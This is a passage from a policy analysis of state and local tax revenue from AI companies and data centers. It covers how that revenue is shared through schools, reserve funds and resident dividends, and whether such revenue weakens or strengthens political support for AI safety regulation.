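Conditions have since become less favorable. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, as could power plants built for data centers that never open. Brookings reports that the annual cost of power supply in the PJM grid region, which covers 13 states including Virginia, rose more than sixfold in one year, from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, and attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centers. Customers began paying the higher amount in June 2025, after the data in both studies end. The data centers' share comes to roughly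 $125 for each of the region's 65 million people, though businesses pay part of it. Many of these people live in counties or states that collect no tax from the data centers raising their bills.

### Dollars per resident

Tax revenue could compensate such people, but the amount available depends greatly on where they live.

| Source of revenue | Annual revenue | Residents | Revenue per resident |
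|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County's data centers (2027) | $1.3 billion | About 445,000 | $2,900 |
| Virginia's electricity surtax, at its cap | $600 million | About 8.8 million | $68 |
| California's income tax on stock pay at ten technology companies | $14 billion | About 39.4 million | $355 |

California collects only about five times as much per resident as Virginia's surtax would raise. If Virginia divided Loudoun's revenue among all Virginians, each would receive about $147, twice as much as the surtax could provide.

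### Local schools and tax cuts

A county can spend data center revenue on services, such as schools, or use it to cut other taxes. Parents gain most from school spending, while property owners gain most from a tax cut. Residents of a neighboring county get neither benefit, even if they live closer to the data center than most people in the county that taxes it.

A large increase in revenue does not always improve teaching. In *School District Revenue Shocks, Resource Allocations, and Student Achievement*, Brunner, Hoen and Hyman (2022) found that American school districts that gained revenue from wind farms spent much more on buildings but only modestly more on running their schools, and test scores did not improve. Wind turbines, like servers, lose taxable value as they age, which gives a district reason to put up a building instead of hiring teachers it may not be able to keep.

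State aid can spread some of the benefit. Virginia gives less school aid to counties with valuable real estate, high incomes or large taxable sales, so a data center's building reduces the aid its county receives and leaves more for others. But the formula does not count computers, so a county that taxes servers keeps that revenue without losing aid.

Much of the benefit within the county can end up in house prices. Suppose a county with 50,000 homes uses $40 million a year from data centers to cut property taxes by $800 per home. If buyers expect the cut to last and could earn 5 percent on their money elsewhere, they will pay up to $16,000 more for a house there ($800 ÷ 0.05). Economists call this capitalization. People who owned homes when the county announced the cut receive nearly the whole gain, because later buyers pay for the lower taxes through the higher purchase price.

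Renters do worse than owners. A landlord whose tax bill falls has no reason to lower the rent if other tenants would pay it, and may be able to raise it if the schools improve. Owners gain less in a county with plenty of land and permissive zoning, because new houses hold prices down and newcomers share the benefit.

Capitalization also makes homeowners dependent on data centers. If the companies leave and the county restores the old tax, a family that paid $16,000 extra for its house loses that money and owes another $800 a year.

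### A state's general fund

Money in a state's general budget reaches people in every county. California plans to spend about $250 billion from its General Fund this year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 2* (2026). About half goes to schools, community colleges and public universities, and another third to health and human services, chiefly Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes. If the $14 billion from stock pay is divided the same way, education receives about $7 billion and health and human services nearly $5 billion. A child in the Central Valley benefits as much as one in Palo Alto, but an adult with private health insurance and no children in school may notice little.

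Legislators can freely spend only part of a windfall. In late 2025, the state's budget analysts expected $11 billion more revenue than previously estimated. Courthouse News reported that constitutional rules would send about $7 billion of it to education and $3.4 billion to the state's rainy day fund, leaving well under $1 billion for everything else. The state also had to cover $1.3 billion in costs that a new federal law had shifted to it. Using AI revenue for a new purpose, such as helping workers who lose their jobs to automation, would therefore require a much larger windfall or a change in the rules.

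### Saving a windfall

In November 2026, California's voters approved Proposition 2, which requires the state to save more (Yu 2026, *Prop. 2*). The state already had to deposit at least 0.75 percent of General Fund taxes in its rainy day fund each year, until the fund reached 10 percent of those taxes. Proposition 2 raises that limit to 20 percent. If the taxes are about $250 billion, the limit rises from $25 billion to $50 billion.

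Saving leaves less money for people who would have received it sooner. Under the old rule, once the fund was full, further deposits had to go to infrastructure such as highways and housing. Opponents quoted in the California Secretary of State's voter guide argued that the measure also made taxpayer rebates less likely, because deposits no longer count toward the state's constitutional spending limit. The measure also extends extra debt payments from 2030 to 2040. So far these payments have gone toward pensions and health care for retired state employees, so part of an AI windfall goes to benefits the state promised long before the boom.

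At the minimum rate, deposits come to about $1.9 billion a year, so the additional $25 billion in the larger fund would take 13 years to fill. Under the formula that the Legislative Analyst's Office describes, deposits rise above the minimum only when taxes on capital gains, which shareholders owe when they sell at a profit, exceed 8 percent of General Fund taxes. Stock units count as wages when they vest, so even a sharp rise in stock pay would not trigger the larger deposits.

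Even a full fund would not cover a severe crash. The Legislative Analyst's Office warns that revenue losses over several years can add up to half of a year's General Fund revenue, or about $125 billion. A $50 billion fund would cover 40 percent of that. The office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) reports that the governor's proposed budget in May 2026 relied on $20 billion in reserves even though income tax revenue had grown by nearly half in three years. The office now wants any revenue above its forecast to go to reserves or debt. Sisney (2026), in *California's fiscal health*, considers the state's finances perhaps the strongest in many years but agrees that the state must keep preparing for such risks.

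A rainy day fund helps people who depend on state services in the next downturn, but that downturn may use it up. A permanent fund lasts longer because it spends only its investment returns. If California saved the whole $14 billion each year for five years, it would have $70 billion. At a 4 percent return, the fund could pay out $2.8 billion a year, or about $71 per resident. It would keep paying even after the companies or their employees had left the state. The fund should avoid buying shares in the same AI companies, because a crash would then reduce both the fund and the state's tax revenue.

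### Cash to residents

Alaska has the best-known state dividend. It puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund and has paid residents from the fund's earnings since 1982. Each eligible resident, including children, received $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Equal payments matter most to people with little money. A $1,000 dividend adds 5 percent to an income of $20,000 and 0.1 percent to an income of $1 million.

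Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether the dividend led Alaskans to stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. The share of people with jobs did not fall, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason employment did not fall is that residents spent the money locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in work. A dividend that a state pays for by taxing its own residents would have less of this effect, because the tax would leave them with less to spend.

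Alaska also has to weigh its dividend against other spending. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend to about half the formula amount, and the state has since used much of the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Cutting everyone's payment by the same amount takes the largest share of income from the poorest residents.

A fixed payment would also fall behind if AI made its owners much richer. Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the ownership of machines and companies. They conclude that a basic income can lastingly reduce inequality only if it grows with the income from capital. Income from shared ownership does so automatically. A state with no AI companies can also benefit from shared ownership, because its fund can buy shares in companies based anywhere.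 The state still needs money to buy the shares, and if their price already reflects the profits investors expect, it will earn only a normal return unless profits from AI are higher than expected.

### When benefits attract newcomers

Generous payments can draw people from other states. David Wildasin analyzed this in *Income Redistribution in a Common Labor Market* (1991). His argument is the reverse of the one about mobile capital. If low-wage workers can move freely, they keep arriving in a generous state until

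w + b = y

where w is the wage they can earn there, b is the benefit and y is what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose y is $30,000 and the state pays a benefit of $2,000. Newcomers push the local wage down to $28,000, and low-wage workers who already lived there end up no better off. Employers gain from cheaper labor and landowners from higher rents, at the taxpayers' expense. A state that expects this will pay less than its voters would like.

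Real people move far less readily. *An Empirical Analysis of the Welfare Magnet Debate Using the NLSY* (Levine and Zimmerman, 1999) found little sign that poor single mothers in the United States moved to states with higher welfare payments. *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven, 2020) found a larger response in Denmark. When the country roughly halved benefits for newcomers from outside the European Union, many fewer arrived. Those immigrants were already leaving home and had to choose a destination, as a company does when it picks a site for its next data center.

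A payment of $68 or $355 a year would hardly persuade anyone to move to another state. Benefits worth $2,900 in a county like Loudoun might persuade some families, especially those already looking for a house in the region. But where housing is scarce, a higher house price or rent offsets much of the benefit, and with it much of the reason to come. Homeowners then receive the money that newcomers would otherwise have shared.

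A state has few legal ways to reserve the money for established residents. Alaska's first dividend plan paid $50 for each year a person had lived there since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and Alaska now pays the same amount to everyone who meets its residency rules. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), the Court also rejected a California rule that limited new residents' welfare payments during their first year to what their previous state would have paid. Alaska still requires a full calendar year of residence before the first dividend, which discourages people from moving there just to collect a check but makes little difference to someone who plans to stay.

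## Effects on political support for AI oversight

Money from AI could affect support for AI oversight, meaning rules that make AI developers publish how they guard against dangerous failures, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A county that pays for its schools with data center taxes may hesitate to upset the industry, and a resident who gets a yearly check funded by the industry may come to like it.

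Support for AI oversight and opposition to data centers are separate positions. Someone who welcomes a data center can also want strict safety rules, and an opponent can have no opinion about the rules. The table lists four ways taxes and their proceeds could affect support for oversight. Most of the evidence comes from other industries.

| What happens | Likely effect on oversight | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other industries |
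|---|---|---|---|
| A government comes to depend on AI revenue | Weaker | A few state laws and vetoes | Oil and gas regions |
| Residents receive a share of the gains | Unclear | Surveys about hypothetical payments | Carbon rebates, wind farms, nuclear waste |
| A tax pays for regulators | Stronger | Proposals only | Tobacco, banking |
| Residents see costs but no gains | Stronger, if anger at data centers extends to AI developers | Polls and local votes | Wind turbines |

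### Governments that live on an industry's taxes

A rule that makes an industry less profitable also reduces the revenue of the government that taxes it. California collects about $14 billion a year in taxes on stock pay at ten technology companies. If a safety rule lowered their share prices by 1 percent, and the same number of shares vested, the state would lose about $140 million a year. California would bear that loss alone, while most of the people the rule protects live elsewhere.

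Research on oil and gas gives some reason to expect such governments to regulate their main industry lightly. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008), in *Lessons from Strange Cases*, studied US states over 73 years and found that those more dependent on natural resources had slower growth and less competitive elections. Officials who face little electoral competition can more easily side with a dominant industry, though the study did not measure regulation.

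Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2015) came closer in *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, which follows American districts where new drilling methods set off a boom in shale oil and gas. Republican candidates gained votes after a boom began, and the districts' members of Congress voted more conservatively, even on issues unrelated to energy. Geology largely determined where the booms happened, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But a shale boom pays landowners and workers as well as the government, and the study cannot show which of these payments changed the politics. Data centers, by contrast, employ few people, so a county's budget can depend on them even when very few of its voters earn a living from them.

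Some governments regulate industries they depend on for revenue. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil fields since 1991. New Mexico, which gets a large part of its budget from oil and gas, adopted a rule in 2021 that requires producers to capture 98 percent of their gas by the end of 2026. A state that taxes the pay of an AI developer's staff may be more cautious about regulation, because the developer can move its staff elsewhere, while oil deposits stay where they are.

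### Three states with frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to report an incident within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

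These states passed laws even though they host part of the industry. But New York and Illinois are weak tests of whether depending on the industry for revenue discourages regulation. New York's budget depends much more on Wall Street than on AI developers. Illinois hosts many data centers, but its law regulates the companies that develop models, and the leading ones are mostly in California. Auditing those companies' models does not reduce the property tax collected on data centers in Illinois.

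California is a better test, and its record is mixed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. The two decisions fit the idea that a dependent state will accept rules that cost companies little and resist those that cost them a lot. But Newsom also objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, and we can't tell from two decisions by one governor which reason mattered more.

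Even California depends only moderately on revenue from AI. The $14 billion is less than 6 percent of the General Fund, whereas coal provided 11.4 percent of Montana's tax revenue in the year after the state raised its coal tax. If AI's share of California's revenue doubled, the state's past willingness to regulate AI would be a less reliable guide to its future willingness.

A governor who wants a reputation for being friendly to business can resist AI oversight even when no tax revenue is at stake. In 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, the largest data center market, vetoed a bill on AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire, warning that it would discourage jobs and investment. The bill would hardly have affected the taxes that data centers pay.

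### Threats to leave over rules

AI companies have warned that regulation, as well as taxes, could lead people and businesses to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, because the bill would also have applied to developers based elsewhere that did business in the state.

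He answers with the same argument that supports destination-based taxes. New York's law covers models used in New York, wherever the developer is based. About a fifth of Americans live in the three states with frontier AI laws, so a company would have to give up a large market to avoid all three laws.

A developer could still move to punish a state for its rules. If it moved its staff from California to Texas, California would gradually lose the income tax on their pay. But the developer would still have to follow California's rules for as long as it served Californians, and it would lose the advantages of the Bay Area cluster, which makes the threat less believable. Even so, the threat could lead a state that depends on the revenue to weaken its rules, even ones that companies cannot escape by moving.

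Opponents of state rules have focused on politics instead. In 2025, AI investors and executives backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Others in the industry want Congress to override state AI laws. Not all developers oppose state rules, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

### Do dividends win support?

Almazora (2026), in *Trump urges data centers to pay communities a ‘dividend’ for support*, reported in October that the president wanted data center operators to overcome local opposition by paying residents. The closest large experiment with this approach is the carbon dividend, which returns carbon tax revenue to the public.

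Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied such payments in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. They surveyed the same people in Canada five times before, during and after the country introduced a national carbon tax with rebates in 2019, and ran one large survey in Switzerland. Many people in both countries did not know about the rebates or greatly underestimated them. When the researchers told some respondents how much they received, support for the tax rose modestly in Switzerland but may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty explained people's views of the rebate better than what they gained from it.

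The way governments pay rebates may be part of the reason. The Swiss rebate arrives as a discount on health insurance bills, and Canadians at first received theirs through income tax returns. A separate check with a clear label, like Alaska's, might do better. But Canada later switched to quarterly payments and still ended its consumer carbon tax in 2025. Unlike a carbon rebate, an AI dividend need not come with higher fuel prices, so residents would have less to resent.

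Payments to people who live near a project have a mixed record too. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen et al., 2019) reports a survey of 1,705 people who lived within five miles of a turbine. Only 8 percent had a negative view of the local project. People who received payments were more positive, but many were landowners who had agreed to host turbines, so they may have liked the project beforehand. People who considered the planning process fair were also more positive.

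Offering money can even reduce support. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a 1993 survey in which about 51 percent of residents of a Swiss village said they would accept a nuclear waste site there. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, only 25 percent did. Apparently, some people who would have accepted the site as a civic duty were unwilling to do so for money. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020) report that residents near Danish wind farms described compensation as bribery. *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (Collins, 2026) reports the same reaction to a data center developer's offer of $10,000.

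### The price of a neighbor's support

In June 2026, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, asked more than 3,200 Americans about a data center in their area. It then asked the 2,642 who did not support one how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount. People with higher incomes asked for more, with a median of $50,000 among those earning over $150,000.

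If people acted as they said they would in the survey, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of those who did not already support the data center, raising support from about 17 to 59 percent. The institute calculates that this would cost $240 million in a county of median size. That is about 1.4 percent of the investment in a $17 billion campus like the one near Atlanta, and less than many states give up in sales tax.

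Most taxes would take far longer to produce that much. At 5 percent interest, a single payment of $10,000 is worth $500 a year. Loudoun County's $2,900 a year per resident would easily cover that, but the $68 from Virginia's electricity surtax would not. A payment limited to the immediate neighbors could be generous, but one for everybody in the state would be too small to change many minds, at least at the prices people quote.

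Those prices are unreliable because nobody in the survey received money or voted on a real project. Other polls also find that support depends on the terms offered, but they don't estimate a price. Rainey Center found that hearing about community benefits shifted voters' support for data centers by a net 28 points, and that 66 percent would require operators to sign benefits agreements before building. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums weakens if companies commit to paying related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage.

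Who operates a data center can matter as much to public support as money. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* (Heering and Voeten 2025) reports an experiment in Germany that asked people to choose between data centers with different features. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of substantial increases in electricity prices. A local dividend from a distant company may therefore win less support than its size suggests.

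Wider plans for sharing AI's gains are popular. In August 2026 the advocacy group CSAIP published *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, a survey on 79 economic policies, including data dividends and a national wealth fund. After reading short arguments for and against each policy, more respondents supported than opposed 61 of them. Job training and other labor policies were more popular than new taxes or public ownership. But people may support a plan to share the gains without liking AI more once they receive the money.

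None of these surveys measures whether a payment would change people's views on safety rules. A payment could reduce their interest in oversight if they came to see the rules as a threat to their income. Suppose a state paid each resident $355 a year from its AI taxes, and opponents of a safety bill claimed that it would cut this revenue by 10 percent. Each resident would stand to lose about $36, which is easy to put in an advertisement, while the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster is much harder to picture. A diversified permanent fund would weaken this argument, because the payment would not depend on AI companies' profits that year.

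### Paying for regulators

Faivre and Cen propose using AI taxes to pay for AI oversight. Regulators need experts, auditing methods and ways to investigate incidents, and they compete with AI companies for staff. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The institute asked for $73 million for 2027. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax would provide steadier funding than yearly budgets that shift with political priorities.

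The sums are small compared with what existing taxes raise. Virginia's electricity surtax, at its cap, brings in $10 million about every six days. A fee of $2 million a year on each of ten developers would raise $20 million a year and would be very unlikely to drive any of them away, so this use of AI revenue is less exposed to tax competition than a dividend for every resident.

Faivre and Cen point to a precedent in tobacco, where the US Food and Drug Administration charges companies fees that help pay for regulating them. Federal law fixes the total, now $712 million a year, and divides it among companies largely by market share, so the agency doesn't lose money when people smoke less. A regulator that instead received a percentage of AI revenue would lose funding when that revenue fell, and might hesitate to approve a rule that slowed the industry's growth. New York's Department of Financial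 Services, which houses the office that will carry out the RAISE Act, already covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

Faivre and Cen warn that legislators may spend the revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for oversight. Even if it does, legislators could cut the regulator's ordinary budget by the same amount. Companies also have more resources and more at stake than the scattered people a tax is supposed to help, so they may win exemptions or narrow definitions. And a company that pays for its harms may feel entitled to cause them, which Faivre and Cen consider especially worrying when the harm is irreversible, as with unsafe AI development. Inspectors funded by a fee would still need the power to stop harmful activity.

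### The backlash against data centers

By 2026 more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on data centers, according to Brookings, and state legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year. Most local bans are temporary. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, counted over 50 counties with bans and at least 88 canceled projects since 2021. Local politics matters as well as public opinion. Support for a state ban was similar in Texas and Michigan, but one Texas county had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan.

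On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026) calculates in *Data Center Doldrums* that this side received 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed.

Opposition grew quickly in national polls too. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that the share of Americans against a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to half in October. Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post–Schar School poll, reports that the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in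 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. Virginia's local governments collected record sums from data centers over those years, so revenue alone was not enough to keep voters comfortable with them.

One reason may be that few people notice the revenue. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. Between January and August, the share of adults who considered data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent. The share who considered them mostly bad for local tax revenue rose from 12 to 21 percent, although most data centers pay at least some local taxes. Homeowners see a power bill every month, but their county rarely tells them how much higher their property tax would have been without data centers.

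Opposition to wind power shows how much such local anger can affect elections. Stokes (2016), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, compared voting districts in Ontario with and without new turbines. The provincial party in power lost 4 to 10 percent of the vote within about three kilometers of them, and voters did not blame the national government for the province's policy. Data centers, like turbines, concentrate their burdens on the people who live nearby. But Ontario's voters were punishing the government that had put turbines near them, not asking for stricter rules on how turbines work.

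### Power bills or AI itself

The clearest evidence that opposition to data centers and support for AI regulation are separate issues comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between a survey that ended in March and another in June and July, while the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. If opposition to data centers created demand for AI rules, that share should have risen too. However, four months may be too short for a change, and many opponents probably wanted regulation already.

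In the same survey, frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI than nonusers but almost as likely to oppose a nearby data center. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of frequent users. Opposition to a nearby data center was 64 percent among nonusers and 60 percent among frequent users.

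More voters name electricity bills than AI as their biggest worry about data centers. In a survey that Lundry describes, 23 percent named higher bills, 15 percent AI harms, 15 percent strain on the grid, and 13 percent water use. OpenAI paid for that survey, but independent results support the same conclusion. Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) found margins of 39 points against data centers for cloud storage and 37 points against data centers for AI, whereas voters favored steel mills and other heavy industry by 21 points. If AI were the main objection, voters should have disliked the AI data centers much more than the cloud storage ones.

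In a November 2025 poll of 1,000 people, expected effects on the community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the poll, concluded in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centers as they judge other large industrial projects.

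The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion the next year. It randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a warehouse, a landfill or a nuclear plant, and concluded that they judged the other facilities on their own merits but used data centers to judge the AI industry as a whole. Opinion may have changed between the two studies, since opposition roughly doubled. But Searchlight's cloud storage result, from September 2026, is hard to reconcile with the institute's conclusion unless people now connect every data center with AI.

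Estimates of how much this affects elections depend on how pollsters ask. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two issues. In the survey OpenAI paid for, 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue. That survey also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about candidates' positions on data centers. Among those asked directly how much the positions had influenced their vote, 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." Among those first asked whether the positions had mattered at all, 33 percent reported any influence.

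Voters may be harder to rally behind AI oversight laws than behind restrictions on data centers. In local advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, an average of 81 percent favored restriction. Five local measures that set up general procedures without mentioning data centers, such as a public vote on large developments, averaged 51 percent support. Laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports also set up procedures, and do not target a building that people can see. Five local votes on land use are slim evidence, however, and polls show broad support for regulating AI.

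### Using construction as leverage

Some politicians want to turn opposition to data centers into support for AI safety rules. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. According to Brookings, it would stop construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment. Companies that now have reason to resist a safety law would then need Congress to pass one before they could build these centers.

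A national pause would also avoid the usual problem with local bans, where the data center goes to the next county, but companies could still build abroad. In the March survey by Clark and colleagues, 35 percent supported a national ban, 20 percent opposed it and 45 percent were not sure.

The plan depends on keeping together people who oppose data centers for different reasons. In *Data Center National Polling* (2026), ARI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, asked voters to choose between a moratorium and clear rules on transparency, community input and protection from higher bills. Voters preferred the rules by 57 to 23 percent, and none of those rules concerns the safety of AI models. In Searchlight's poll, 71 percent wanted data center companies to pay for the electricity they use. A company that did so and also paid its neighbors a dividend might win enough support to build without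 accepting any rule about how it develops AI.
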